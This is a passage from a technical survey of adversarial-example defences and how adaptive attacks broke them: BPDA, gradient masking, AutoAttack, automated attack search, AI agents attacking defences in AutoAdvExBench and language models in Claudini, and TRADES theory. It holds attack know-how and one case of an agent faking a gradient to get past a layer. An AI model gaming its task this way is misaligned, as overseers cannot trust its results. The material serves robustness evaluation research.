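With l levels, the k-th digit of the code for a pixel value x is

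τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

so the ones rise with brightness like the liquid in a thermometer. For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit on the backward pass with

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The table shows both for a pixel value of 0.66 and ten levels.

| Threshold k/l | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
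| Digit τ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand-in τ̂ | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of τ̂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding the stand-in values up gives back the digits. (The paper's formula rounds down, which would make all ten digits zero and is presumably a mistake.) The values are poor approximations, since 0.06 stands in for 1, but the attack uses only their slopes. The attacker feeds the real code 1111110000 into the network, computes how the loss depends on each digit, and adds up the results for the six digits whose slope is 1. The attacker then brightens or darkens the pixel depending on the sign of that sum.

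Small changes to a pixel can still alter its encoding. Within a budget of 8/255, a pixel at 0.66 cannot reach a threshold, but a pixel at 0.62 can drop below 0.6, which changes its sixth digit from one to zero.

Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary PGD could not work on the digits of an encoded input, so they designed an attack that could, called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). Without adversarial training, a thermometer-encoded network kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA at a budget of 8/255. BPDA reduced its accuracy to 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255, no better than an undefended network. Every image therefore had an adversarial example within the 8/255 budget, and LS-PGA had failed to find one for half of them.

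The 80% figure came from combining the encoding with adversarial training that used seven steps of LS-PGA as the inner attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% under LS-PGA, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which was adversarially trained without the encoding, had 47% accuracy under attack.

Thermometer encoding had made adversarial training worse by weakening the attack used in it. The network learned to classify the weak adversarial examples that LS-PGA produced but did not train on the stronger ones that BPDA finds, much as the FGSM-trained networks had not trained on PGD examples. Buckman and colleagues then tested the network with LS-PGA as well, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness. The experiment does not show how well a thermometer-encoded network would do if it trained against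 BPDA.

### Results for all nine

The table compares the accuracy the designers reported with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. The claimed figure for stochastic activation pruning comes from RobustML, a public list of defences and outside tests of them.

| Method | Cause of masking | Data and budget | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Non-differentiable step | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 80% | 30% |
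| Thermometer encoding alone | Non-differentiable step | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Non-differentiable steps, randomness | ImageNet, L2 0.01 (relative to image size) | over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | Nearest-neighbour search | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 51% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet, L∞ 8/255 | 32.8% | 0% |
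| PixelDefend | Vanishing gradients | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing gradients | MNIST, L2 0.005 (per pixel) | over 95% | 55% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | 16% | 15% |

Some designers had published more than one figure. RobustML lists 86% for random resizing and 70% for PixelDefend, so accuracy fell further from the headline claims than the table suggests. Both figures for random resizing count only images that the network had labelled correctly before the attack.

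The input transformations included JPEG compression, cropping, and quilting, which rebuilds an image from small patches of clean images. Their designers had considered it particularly important that the attacker did not know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues combined BPDA with EOT and made the classifier give the wrong label they had chosen for every image. They concede in a footnote that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works, but that is a different threat model.

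Stochastic activation pruning randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step made it useful for the attack, and accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation size of 8/255.

A classifier with a random defence may mislabel an image once by luck, so one error may not mean that the attack works. Athalye and colleagues therefore retested random resizing and activation pruning under a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy was still 0% with random resizing and below 10% with pruning.

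Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made against a first, survived the re-test because its designers had claimed little robustness. They had run a strong iterative attack themselves and published the poor result. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation budget. At 8/255, the re-test measured 47% accuracy for their method, slightly above the 45.8% in the original paper, so the re-test added no stronger attack. The evidence in the method's favour is that PGD sometimes succeeds against the network, and that the original evaluation already included the checks for masking.

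### Warning signs

Several of the broken defences had shown symptoms of masking in their own published results. Athalye and colleagues list five, and Carlini and colleagues add the sixth:

- One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, its search has probably become stuck.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. Adversarial examples transferred from another network had reduced the thermometer-encoded network to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack left 80%.
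- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the picture altogether, so accuracy should reach zero. An unbounded attack by Defense-GAN's designers had fooled even their weakest model only 30% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random changes are far less damaging than well-aimed ones, so a gradient attack that loses to 100,000 random guesses is aiming badly.
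- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.
- Attacks that use no gradients succeed on images where gradient attacks fail. The gradient is extra information and should help. The Boundary Attack exposed the L2 masking in the MNIST networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method in this way.

These symptoms still appear. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), on classifiers for marked ballots, reports an iterative attack that left accuracy at 16% even with a budget of 255/255, enough to turn any pixel from black to white.

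Passing every check does not prove a defence sound. Carlini and colleagues expect some completely ineffective defences to pass their whole checklist. The sixth test is also weak against randomised models, because current gradient-free attacks do badly on them anyway. Masking can also occur without rounding or compression in the design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking in fully differentiable networks.

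### The worst attack for each image

No single attack works best on every image, so evaluators run several. They can combine the results in two ways. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the classifier is still correct on image x after attack a, and 0 if it is not. The weaker method computes the accuracy under each attack and reports the lowest:

min over a of [ mean over x of f(a(x)) ]

Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst attack for each image first and then averaging:

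mean over x of [ min over a of f(a(x)) ]

For example, a classifier might label ten images correctly before any attack. Attack A fools it on images 1 to 4, attack B on images 3 to 6, and attack C on images 7 and 8. Accuracy is 60% under A, 60% under B and 80% under C, so the first method gives 60%. But eight of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so the second method gives 20%.

The second figure is the better estimate of robust accuracy, because a single successful attack is enough to show that the model is not robust on an image. The first formula describes an attacker who must use one method for the whole dataset, which no threat model in this literature requires. The difference is small when the attacks are nearly identical and large when they fail for different reasons, as often happens under gradient masking.

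### The same fault in 2024

In 2024, six years after the attacks and warning signs became public, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that used no adversarial training. It reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Both results were against the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best on the RobustBench ranking.

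The defence makes four copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives them all to the network at once. It reads a prediction from many of the network's layers, including the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that an attack on the final layer leaves most earlier layers with the correct class. For example, an image of a dog altered so that the network classifies it as a car still produces mostly dog-like signals halfway through the network.

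A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions in three steps. It shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across layers is zero, and finally takes the third-highest score for each class. This prevents any single overconfident layer from determining the outcome. The layer that supplies the third-highest score changes as the attacker alters the image, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw as an advantage.

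They also gave evidence against gradient masking. When they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards a class, recognisable features of that class appeared, as often happens with adversarially trained networks. This suggested that the gradients contained real information. From their experiments with variants of CrossMax, they concluded that the method was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

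Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that it was. They plotted the loss around an image and saw a spiky surface, which became much smoother once they fixed the random choices. They also ran a test designed by Zimmermann and colleagues, which retrains the last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find nearly all of these examples, but the attack used in the original evaluation found 60%.

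Their own attack used only known methods. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, ran PGD with EOT on that easier model, and transferred the resulting images to the real defence. Where the defence still classified images correctly, they ran a few more PGD steps on the full defence, with repeated restarts, and many of those images were then misclassified. In their first version, 500 steps of ordinary PGD lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 54%, compared with 62% under AutoAttack, and transfer from the averaged model lowered it to 33%.

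That first version reported 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, and both figures were wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the restarts. The code measured each round's change from the end of the previous round instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow by 8/255 every round. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is plainly visible and far outside the threat model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and corrected their results.

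| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | 72% | 48% |
| Retrained from the released code, AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Retrained from the released code, corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |

The 72% came from a larger combination of models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack it directly. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model under attacks that stay within the budget. But that model too may lack more than half of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured on CIFAR-100. The recognisable gradients were poor evidence of robustness, because a network can have them and still fail on most images.

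Fort also argues that some of the remaining successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence. At a lecture he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of labels. Most people chose the same wrong answers as the model, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. If changes of 8/255 can alter what people see in such small pictures, the usual budget is too large for those images. Two pictures are too few to show how often this happens, and the objection would also apply to every other defence tested at that budget.

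## Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks (2020)

After the failures at ICLR 2018, most designers began attacking their own defences before publishing them. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no new defences had an adaptive evaluation in 2017, one third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences, each under a threat model its designers had used, and weakened every one.

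Each defence had to have passed peer review at a leading machine-learning conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS) and to illustrate an idea that no other defence on the list covered. The team, which included Carlini and Mądry, reported all thirteen results and dropped no defence because of its outcome. Because they chose the defences for variety, the results can't be used to estimate how often published defences fail in general. Three of the thirteen papers lacked an explicit adaptive evaluation, so only the other ten support the claim that adaptive testing had fallen short. The designers of twelve defences replied and confirmed the results.

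None of the attacks needed a new technique. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without checking whether it suited the new defence. ME-Net, for instance, discards random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. Its designers used BPDA to get past the rebuilding step, but did not average the gradient over the random choices. Averaging over 40 draws at each step of the attack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from 50% to 32%.

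The table covers the eight defences with comparable figures. All are for CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity budget of about 8/255, except where noted.

| Defence | Idea | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Keep only the largest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Several networks together spell out a code for each class | 57% | under 5% |
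| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | Several networks that disagree about the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | A different training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| EMPIR | A vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Discard random pixels and rebuild the image | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Blend the input with other images | 57% | 43.9% |
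| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The last three kept a substantial part of their accuracy. For mixup inference, almost all of it came from the underlying network, whose adversarial training gave it 42.5% accuracy without the defence.

Two of the other defences barely changed how much an attacker had to alter the input. One was meant to resist changes to a few pixels, but the typical attack on it altered 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 on an undefended network. The other, for speech recognition, raised the typical change from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. The remaining three, including *The Odds are Odd*, have a step that rejects suspicious inputs, and attacks on them succeeded at least 90% of the time.

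Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping every attack as simple as possible, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack has failed. Six further themes recur in their case studies:

- Attack the whole defence. The designers of the few-pixel defence had made adversarial examples for the bare classifier and then shown that their preprocessing removed them.
- Find the part that matters. One defence combined four terms into a score for each class, but only one term differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone cut accuracy below 5%.
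- Change the objective if the usual one is hard to optimise, for example by aiming at each wrong label in turn.
- Use a consistent loss, meaning one whose higher values really indicate a stronger attack.
- Vary the search method and let it finish. The ensemble-diversity paper had used ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeats and a second kind of attack brought it to zero.
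- Use a strong attack in adversarial training as well as in testing.

These are rules of thumb. The attack that broke EMPIR used a loss that the team knew to be inconsistent, and it worked anyway.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Most of the defences at ICLR 2018 had masked their gradients by accident. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) did so on purpose. Where an ordinary network would use ReLU units, k-WTA keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

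φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise

In the strongest version, k is a tenth of the layer's outputs. As a smaller example, suppose a layer has four outputs, 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and k is 2. The layer passes on 3.00, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.02, the layer passes on 3.00, 0, 2.02 and 0 instead. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 1 and the third by −1, their combined contribution jumps from 2.01 to −2.02, although no output of the first layer moved by more than 0.02. A real network has thousands of outputs in many layers, so these swaps happen constantly and make the loss jagged.

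Between two swaps the network is smooth and its gradient is correct, but that gradient contains no information about the jumps where the swaps occur. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the correct class's lead over its nearest rival as they altered an image in a random direction. The lead stayed roughly level, jumped, and levelled off again, all within changes of 0.1% of the input range, whereas a budget of 8/255 is about thirty times as large. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

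The designers had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps without repeats. They had also tried transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. But two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

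The successful attack measured the average slope of the loss over a neighbourhood about as wide as the budget. A standard way to do this is to draw random changes δⱼ with standard deviation σ, compare the loss on opposite sides of the image, and average over M points:

g(x) = (1 / σ²M) · Σ [ L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ) ] · δⱼ, summed over M/2 pairs

A staircase-shaped loss shows why this helps. Suppose that in one direction the loss repeatedly stays flat for a distance of 0.001 and then jumps by 0.01. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but comparing the loss at points 0.03 to either side of the image gives a rise of 0.6 over a distance of 0.06. The slope is therefore 10, and its sign gives the direction in which the loss increases.

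With 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps, the attack reduced the ordinarily trained k-WTA network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%. (The formula printed in the paper averages the network's own gradients at these points, which on a pure staircase would still give zero. The accompanying text describes differences in the loss, and Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, identify the attack as NES, a method that needs only loss values. The printed formula is therefore probably a slip.)

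k-WTA had also ruined adversarial training, as thermometer encoding had before it. The same type of network reaches over 40% robust accuracy with adversarial training alone. The training attack presumably could not optimise k-WTA's jagged loss well, so it found few useful adversarial examples.

### A loss that points to the wrong place

Asymmetrical adversarial training had no such problem with its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks, and they write that its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

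The defence trains ten detectors, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each learns to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to images of other classes, even after an attacker has altered them. In one version, the classifier picks the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. Write hᵢ(x′) for the score of detector i on the altered image x′. The designers' adaptive attack maximised

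L(x′, y) = max of hᵢ(x′) over all classes i other than the correct class y

This loss measures how high a wrong detector scores, but the attacker needs that score to exceed the correct detector's. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 2.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog. One change raises the scores to 5.0 and 4.0, which raises the loss to 4.0, but the classifier still answers cat. Another change gives 1.2 for cat and 1.5 for dog. The classifier now answers dog, but the loss is only 1.5. An attacker who maximises this loss therefore chooses the first change, which doesn't fool the classifier.

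An inconsistent loss is a different fault from gradient masking, which prevents the attacker from reaching the highest loss. When the loss is inconsistent, its highest point may not be an adversarial example, so even a perfect search could fail, and more steps or restarts would not help. Cevher's picture of a dog, described earlier, shows that cross-entropy can mislead an attacker in the same way.

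The new attack picked a wrong class t and first maximised the lead of its detector,

hₜ(x′) − max of hᵢ(x′) over all classes i other than t

Once t led by a small margin, the attack raised hₜ alone to get past the threshold. It repeated this for all nine wrong classes, with 100 PGD steps each, and kept the best result. With the threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is below what ordinary PGD training achieves. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so 37% may be close to the true value, though nobody has proved it.

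### AutoAttack

Tramèr's team adapted attacks by hand, but Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a test that can be run without adapting it to each defence. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, and AutoAttack's first two attacks correct both problems.

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which lets it explore the whole allowed set. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far to search more finely around it.

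AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy and again with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let s be the logit of the correct class, m the highest logit of any wrong class, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ the three highest logits in descending order. Then

DLR = −(s − m) / (z₁ − z₃)

Suppose the three highest logits are 9, 6 and 3, and the first belongs to the correct class. The loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. If the network's designer multiplies every logit by 1,000, the loss is still −0.5 because the numerator and denominator both grow a thousandfold. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong answer, so a search that found its maximum would find an adversarial example whenever one existed.

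AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted form and 35.93% under the targeted form.

The other two attacks are FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 published models that do not use randomness. They found lower accuracy than reported for 48 of them, with a gap of more than 30 points for eight. The designers of the remaining model had already tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. In nine further tests of randomised models, accuracy was always lower than reported.

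The table shows how the individual attacks performed on three networks.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| k-WTA, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

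Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost three points, and the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other. Several newer defences that had reported better results proved less robust. On the MNIST network, Square Attack did slightly better than the gradient attacks, even under the L-infinity norm used in training. The two-point gap is weak evidence against the conjecture that gradient-based attackers are the main threat, though Mądry and colleagues' own PGD with many restarts had come within a point of the same result.

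On the k-WTA network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack found them for most images. Another CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but 0% under APGD with DLR. AutoAttack is reliable largely because its four attacks rarely all fail on the same network.

The most robust MNIST network in the study came from a method designed to produce certificates. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and proofs covered 93.32% of the test images, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.64 points.

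### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, so it restricts entry to models on which a fixed attack has a fair chance. Each of the three restrictions mentioned earlier removes a known obstacle:

- The model's gradients must not be zero in general. Otherwise three of the four attacks have nothing to follow.
- The model must give the same output each time it sees the same image. Otherwise robust accuracy has no single obvious meaning, and the noise disrupts attacks. For randomised models, Croce and Hein had to average 20 gradients at every step and leave out FAB, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them.
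- The model must not run an optimisation procedure for each input. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN showed how such a loop can mask gradients.

The rules do not exclude every defence that masks gradients. k-WTA satisfies all three because its gradients are misleading but not zero, it uses no randomness, and it runs no inner loop. AutoAttack reduced one k-WTA network to 18.50% accuracy, but the hand-made attack reduced a similar one to almost zero. RobustBench therefore also accepts adaptive evaluations from outside researchers, and lists the lower accuracy if an attack within the budget beats AutoAttack.

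### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues gave two reasons for their claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. First, they argued informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. Second, AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that their own attacks had broken completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject inputs.

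Both reasons concern attacks fixed in advance. Yao and colleagues automated some of the adapting itself. They noticed that experts usually change three things: the attack and its settings, the loss, and the layers that obstruct gradients. Their program searches over combinations of all three:

1. It makes altered copies of the network, replacing layers by BPDA or removing them, and keeps the copy that yields the most adversarial examples for the original.
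2. It tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats this until one combination is left.
3. It sets aside the images that this attack fools and searches for another attack on the rest, up to three attacks in all.

On 10 of 24 defences, the search found adversarial examples for between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the images than AutoAttack did. On the other 14 the results were similar, and the attacks it found typically ran twice as fast. Three defences also allow a comparison with attacks that experts had designed by hand:

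| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (one of the thirteen) | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| A detector-based defence by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

For k-WTA, Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search so that the program could not rediscover the known attack, and it found another that worked nearly as well. For the third defence, they let the program combine eight attacks instead of three, and it beat the designers' adaptive evaluation. On a k-WTA network with a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 63.56% under the usual time limit to 17.70% when each attack could take up to 30 seconds per image.

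The search hardly improved on AutoAttack for five leading adversarially trained models, changing accuracy by at most 0.08 points. Those models have no unusual components to get around, so the program had little to adapt. It also built its attacks from existing ones, and Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that such tools could not invent a truly new kind of attack.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could read a defence's code and write their own attack, without depending on a fixed list of parts. They started from more than 600,000 research papers, narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code, and got 46 of these to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified defences from a training course. An AI agent receives the code, the perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It breaks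 a defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half the accuracy on the originals.

The best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 (21%). An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Most attempts failed before attack strategy mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the real defences to run in the required form and 22 to produce gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. In one case the agent got past a non-differentiable layer by writing a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixels.

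A few months later, in the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that several agents combined broke 37%. These scores describe the models of mid-2025, and better programming agents can overcome difficulties with old code. Even an agent that made no mistakes might not reach 100%, because some defences may be robust enough to count as unbroken. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network would narrowly qualify, with 87.14% natural accuracy and 44.04% under AutoAttack.

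By 2026, AI agents were designing attack methods that beat the best human ones, though against language models rather than image classifiers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents, including one based on Claude Opus 4.6, started from more than 30 published attacks and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. Their attacks outperformed every earlier method, even after a standard automated search had tuned the best of the earlier ones. Most of the gain came from recombining known components and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare.

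But breaking the thirteen defences of 2020 had also required only recombining known components. The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated therefore still holds for any fixed set of attacks, but it is too strong for agents that can study a defence and revise their approach. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for new defences, as Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack.

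## TRADES and the two parts of robust error

Mądry and colleagues' training objective has a single term, the loss on the worst altered image. That loss can be high because the network misclassifies the original image, or because it classifies the original correctly but a small change to the image changes its answer. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019; not the Zhang team that re-tested the 2024 defence) separated these two failures and derived a bound on their sum that training can approximately minimise. Their method, TRADES ("TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization"), adds to ordinary training a penalty on predictions that change when the image does. The weight of the penalty determines how much natural accuracy is traded for robustness.

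### Natural error and boundary error

The theory covers problems with two classes. The label Y is +1 or −1, and the classifier computes a score f(X) whose sign is its answer, so the product f(X)Y is positive when the answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues define three errors:

- The natural error is the probability that f(X)Y ≤ 0.
- The robust error is the probability that f(X′)Y ≤ 0 for at least one X′ within ε of X.
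- The boundary error is the probability that f(X)Y > 0 although some X′ within ε of X has a score of zero or of the opposite sign.

They are related by an exact identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Every input that counts towards the robust error falls into exactly one of two groups. If the classifier gets the unaltered input wrong, the input belongs to the natural error. All such inputs count towards the robust error, because leaving the input alone is an allowed change. If the classifier gets the unaltered input right, some allowed change must reverse the sign of the score, so the input lies within ε of the decision boundary and belongs to the boundary error. The robust error is therefore the sum of the natural and boundary errors. This holds for every classifier, data distribution and norm.

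Measured accuracies give the same split. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.14% natural accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural error is 12.86%, and its boundary error is at least 43.10%, since a stronger attack could find more failures. More than three quarters of its known failures are on images it classifies correctly when unaltered.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian, any classifier that labels half of the inputs positive must have a minimum share of inputs near its boundary. The share within a small distance ε of the boundary is at least a fixed multiple of ε. For a Gaussian, a flat boundary through the centre gives the smallest share. If the variance is 1/(2π) in every direction, that share is about 2ε, however many pixels the input has.

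### The striped example

Lowering one part of the error can raise the other by more. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which they divide into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on up to 1.

The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the most probable label, follows the stripes exactly and makes no natural errors. But an attacker who may move an input by 0.1 can always reach a stripe of the other class, so the robust error is 1. For example, an input at 0.03 can move to 0.13, and one at 0.17 can move to 0.07. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong on half of the inputs, but no change to an input can alter its prediction. The table also shows a classifier that predicts "negative" below 0.5 and "positive" above.

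| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One boundary, at 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always positive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

No classifier can have a robust error below 0.5 here. Each input in a negative stripe forms a pair with the positive input 0.1 to its right. A classifier that is robustly correct on the negative input predicts "negative" everywhere within 0.1 of it, so it misclassifies the positive one. At least one input in every pair therefore counts as a robust error.

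Tsipras and colleagues had already proved, with a different artificial distribution, that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The striped example is simpler, but in it an allowed change alters the true class as well as the classifier's answer, so it is a doubtful model of photographs.

### Losses that stand in for errors

Each error counts mistakes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training cannot minimise it directly. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss φ(f(X)Y), such as the hinge loss φ(α) = max(1 − α, 0). The hinge loss is 0 for a score of 1 on the correct side, 1 for a score of zero, and 2 for a score of 1 on the wrong side.

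A low surrogate loss is useful only if it implies few mistakes. Consider a group of identical inputs, 80% of which are positive. "Positive" is the better answer, with an error of 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the classifier gives these inputs the score α, their average hinge loss is

0.8 · max(1 − α, 0) + 0.2 · max(1 + α, 0)

The lowest loss is 0.4, at α = 1. If the score α is zero or negative, the lowest loss is 1, at α = 0. A classifier that gives the worse answer therefore has a loss at least 0.6 above the minimum. A loss is classification-calibrated if there is such a gap for every mix of labels except an even split, where neither answer is better.

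If θ is the extra error caused by the worse answer, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the example, then the ψ-transform ψ(θ) is the gap in the loss for inputs of that kind. If the gap is not a convex function of θ, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. Convexity makes the relation between error and loss hold for averages over many kinds of input. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed in 2006 that ψ applied to a classifier's excess error is at most its excess loss, with both excesses measured from the lowest value any classifier can reach. The inverse ψ⁻¹ therefore converts an excess loss into an upper limit on the excess error.

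Zhang and colleagues list four calibrated losses. The last column gives the limit that follows from an excess loss of 0.05.

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ | 0.05 |
| Exponential | exp(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.31 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + exp(−α)) | ½(1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ) log₂(1 + θ) | 0.26 |

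Most networks use cross-entropy, which in the two-class case is the logistic loss and gives a much weaker guarantee than the hinge loss.

### The upper bound

The main theorem limits how far a classifier's robust error can exceed R*, the lowest natural error that any classifier can have. For every distribution, every classifier f and every positive number λ,

robust error − R* ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess loss) + E[ max over X′ of φ( f(X) f(X′) / λ ) ]

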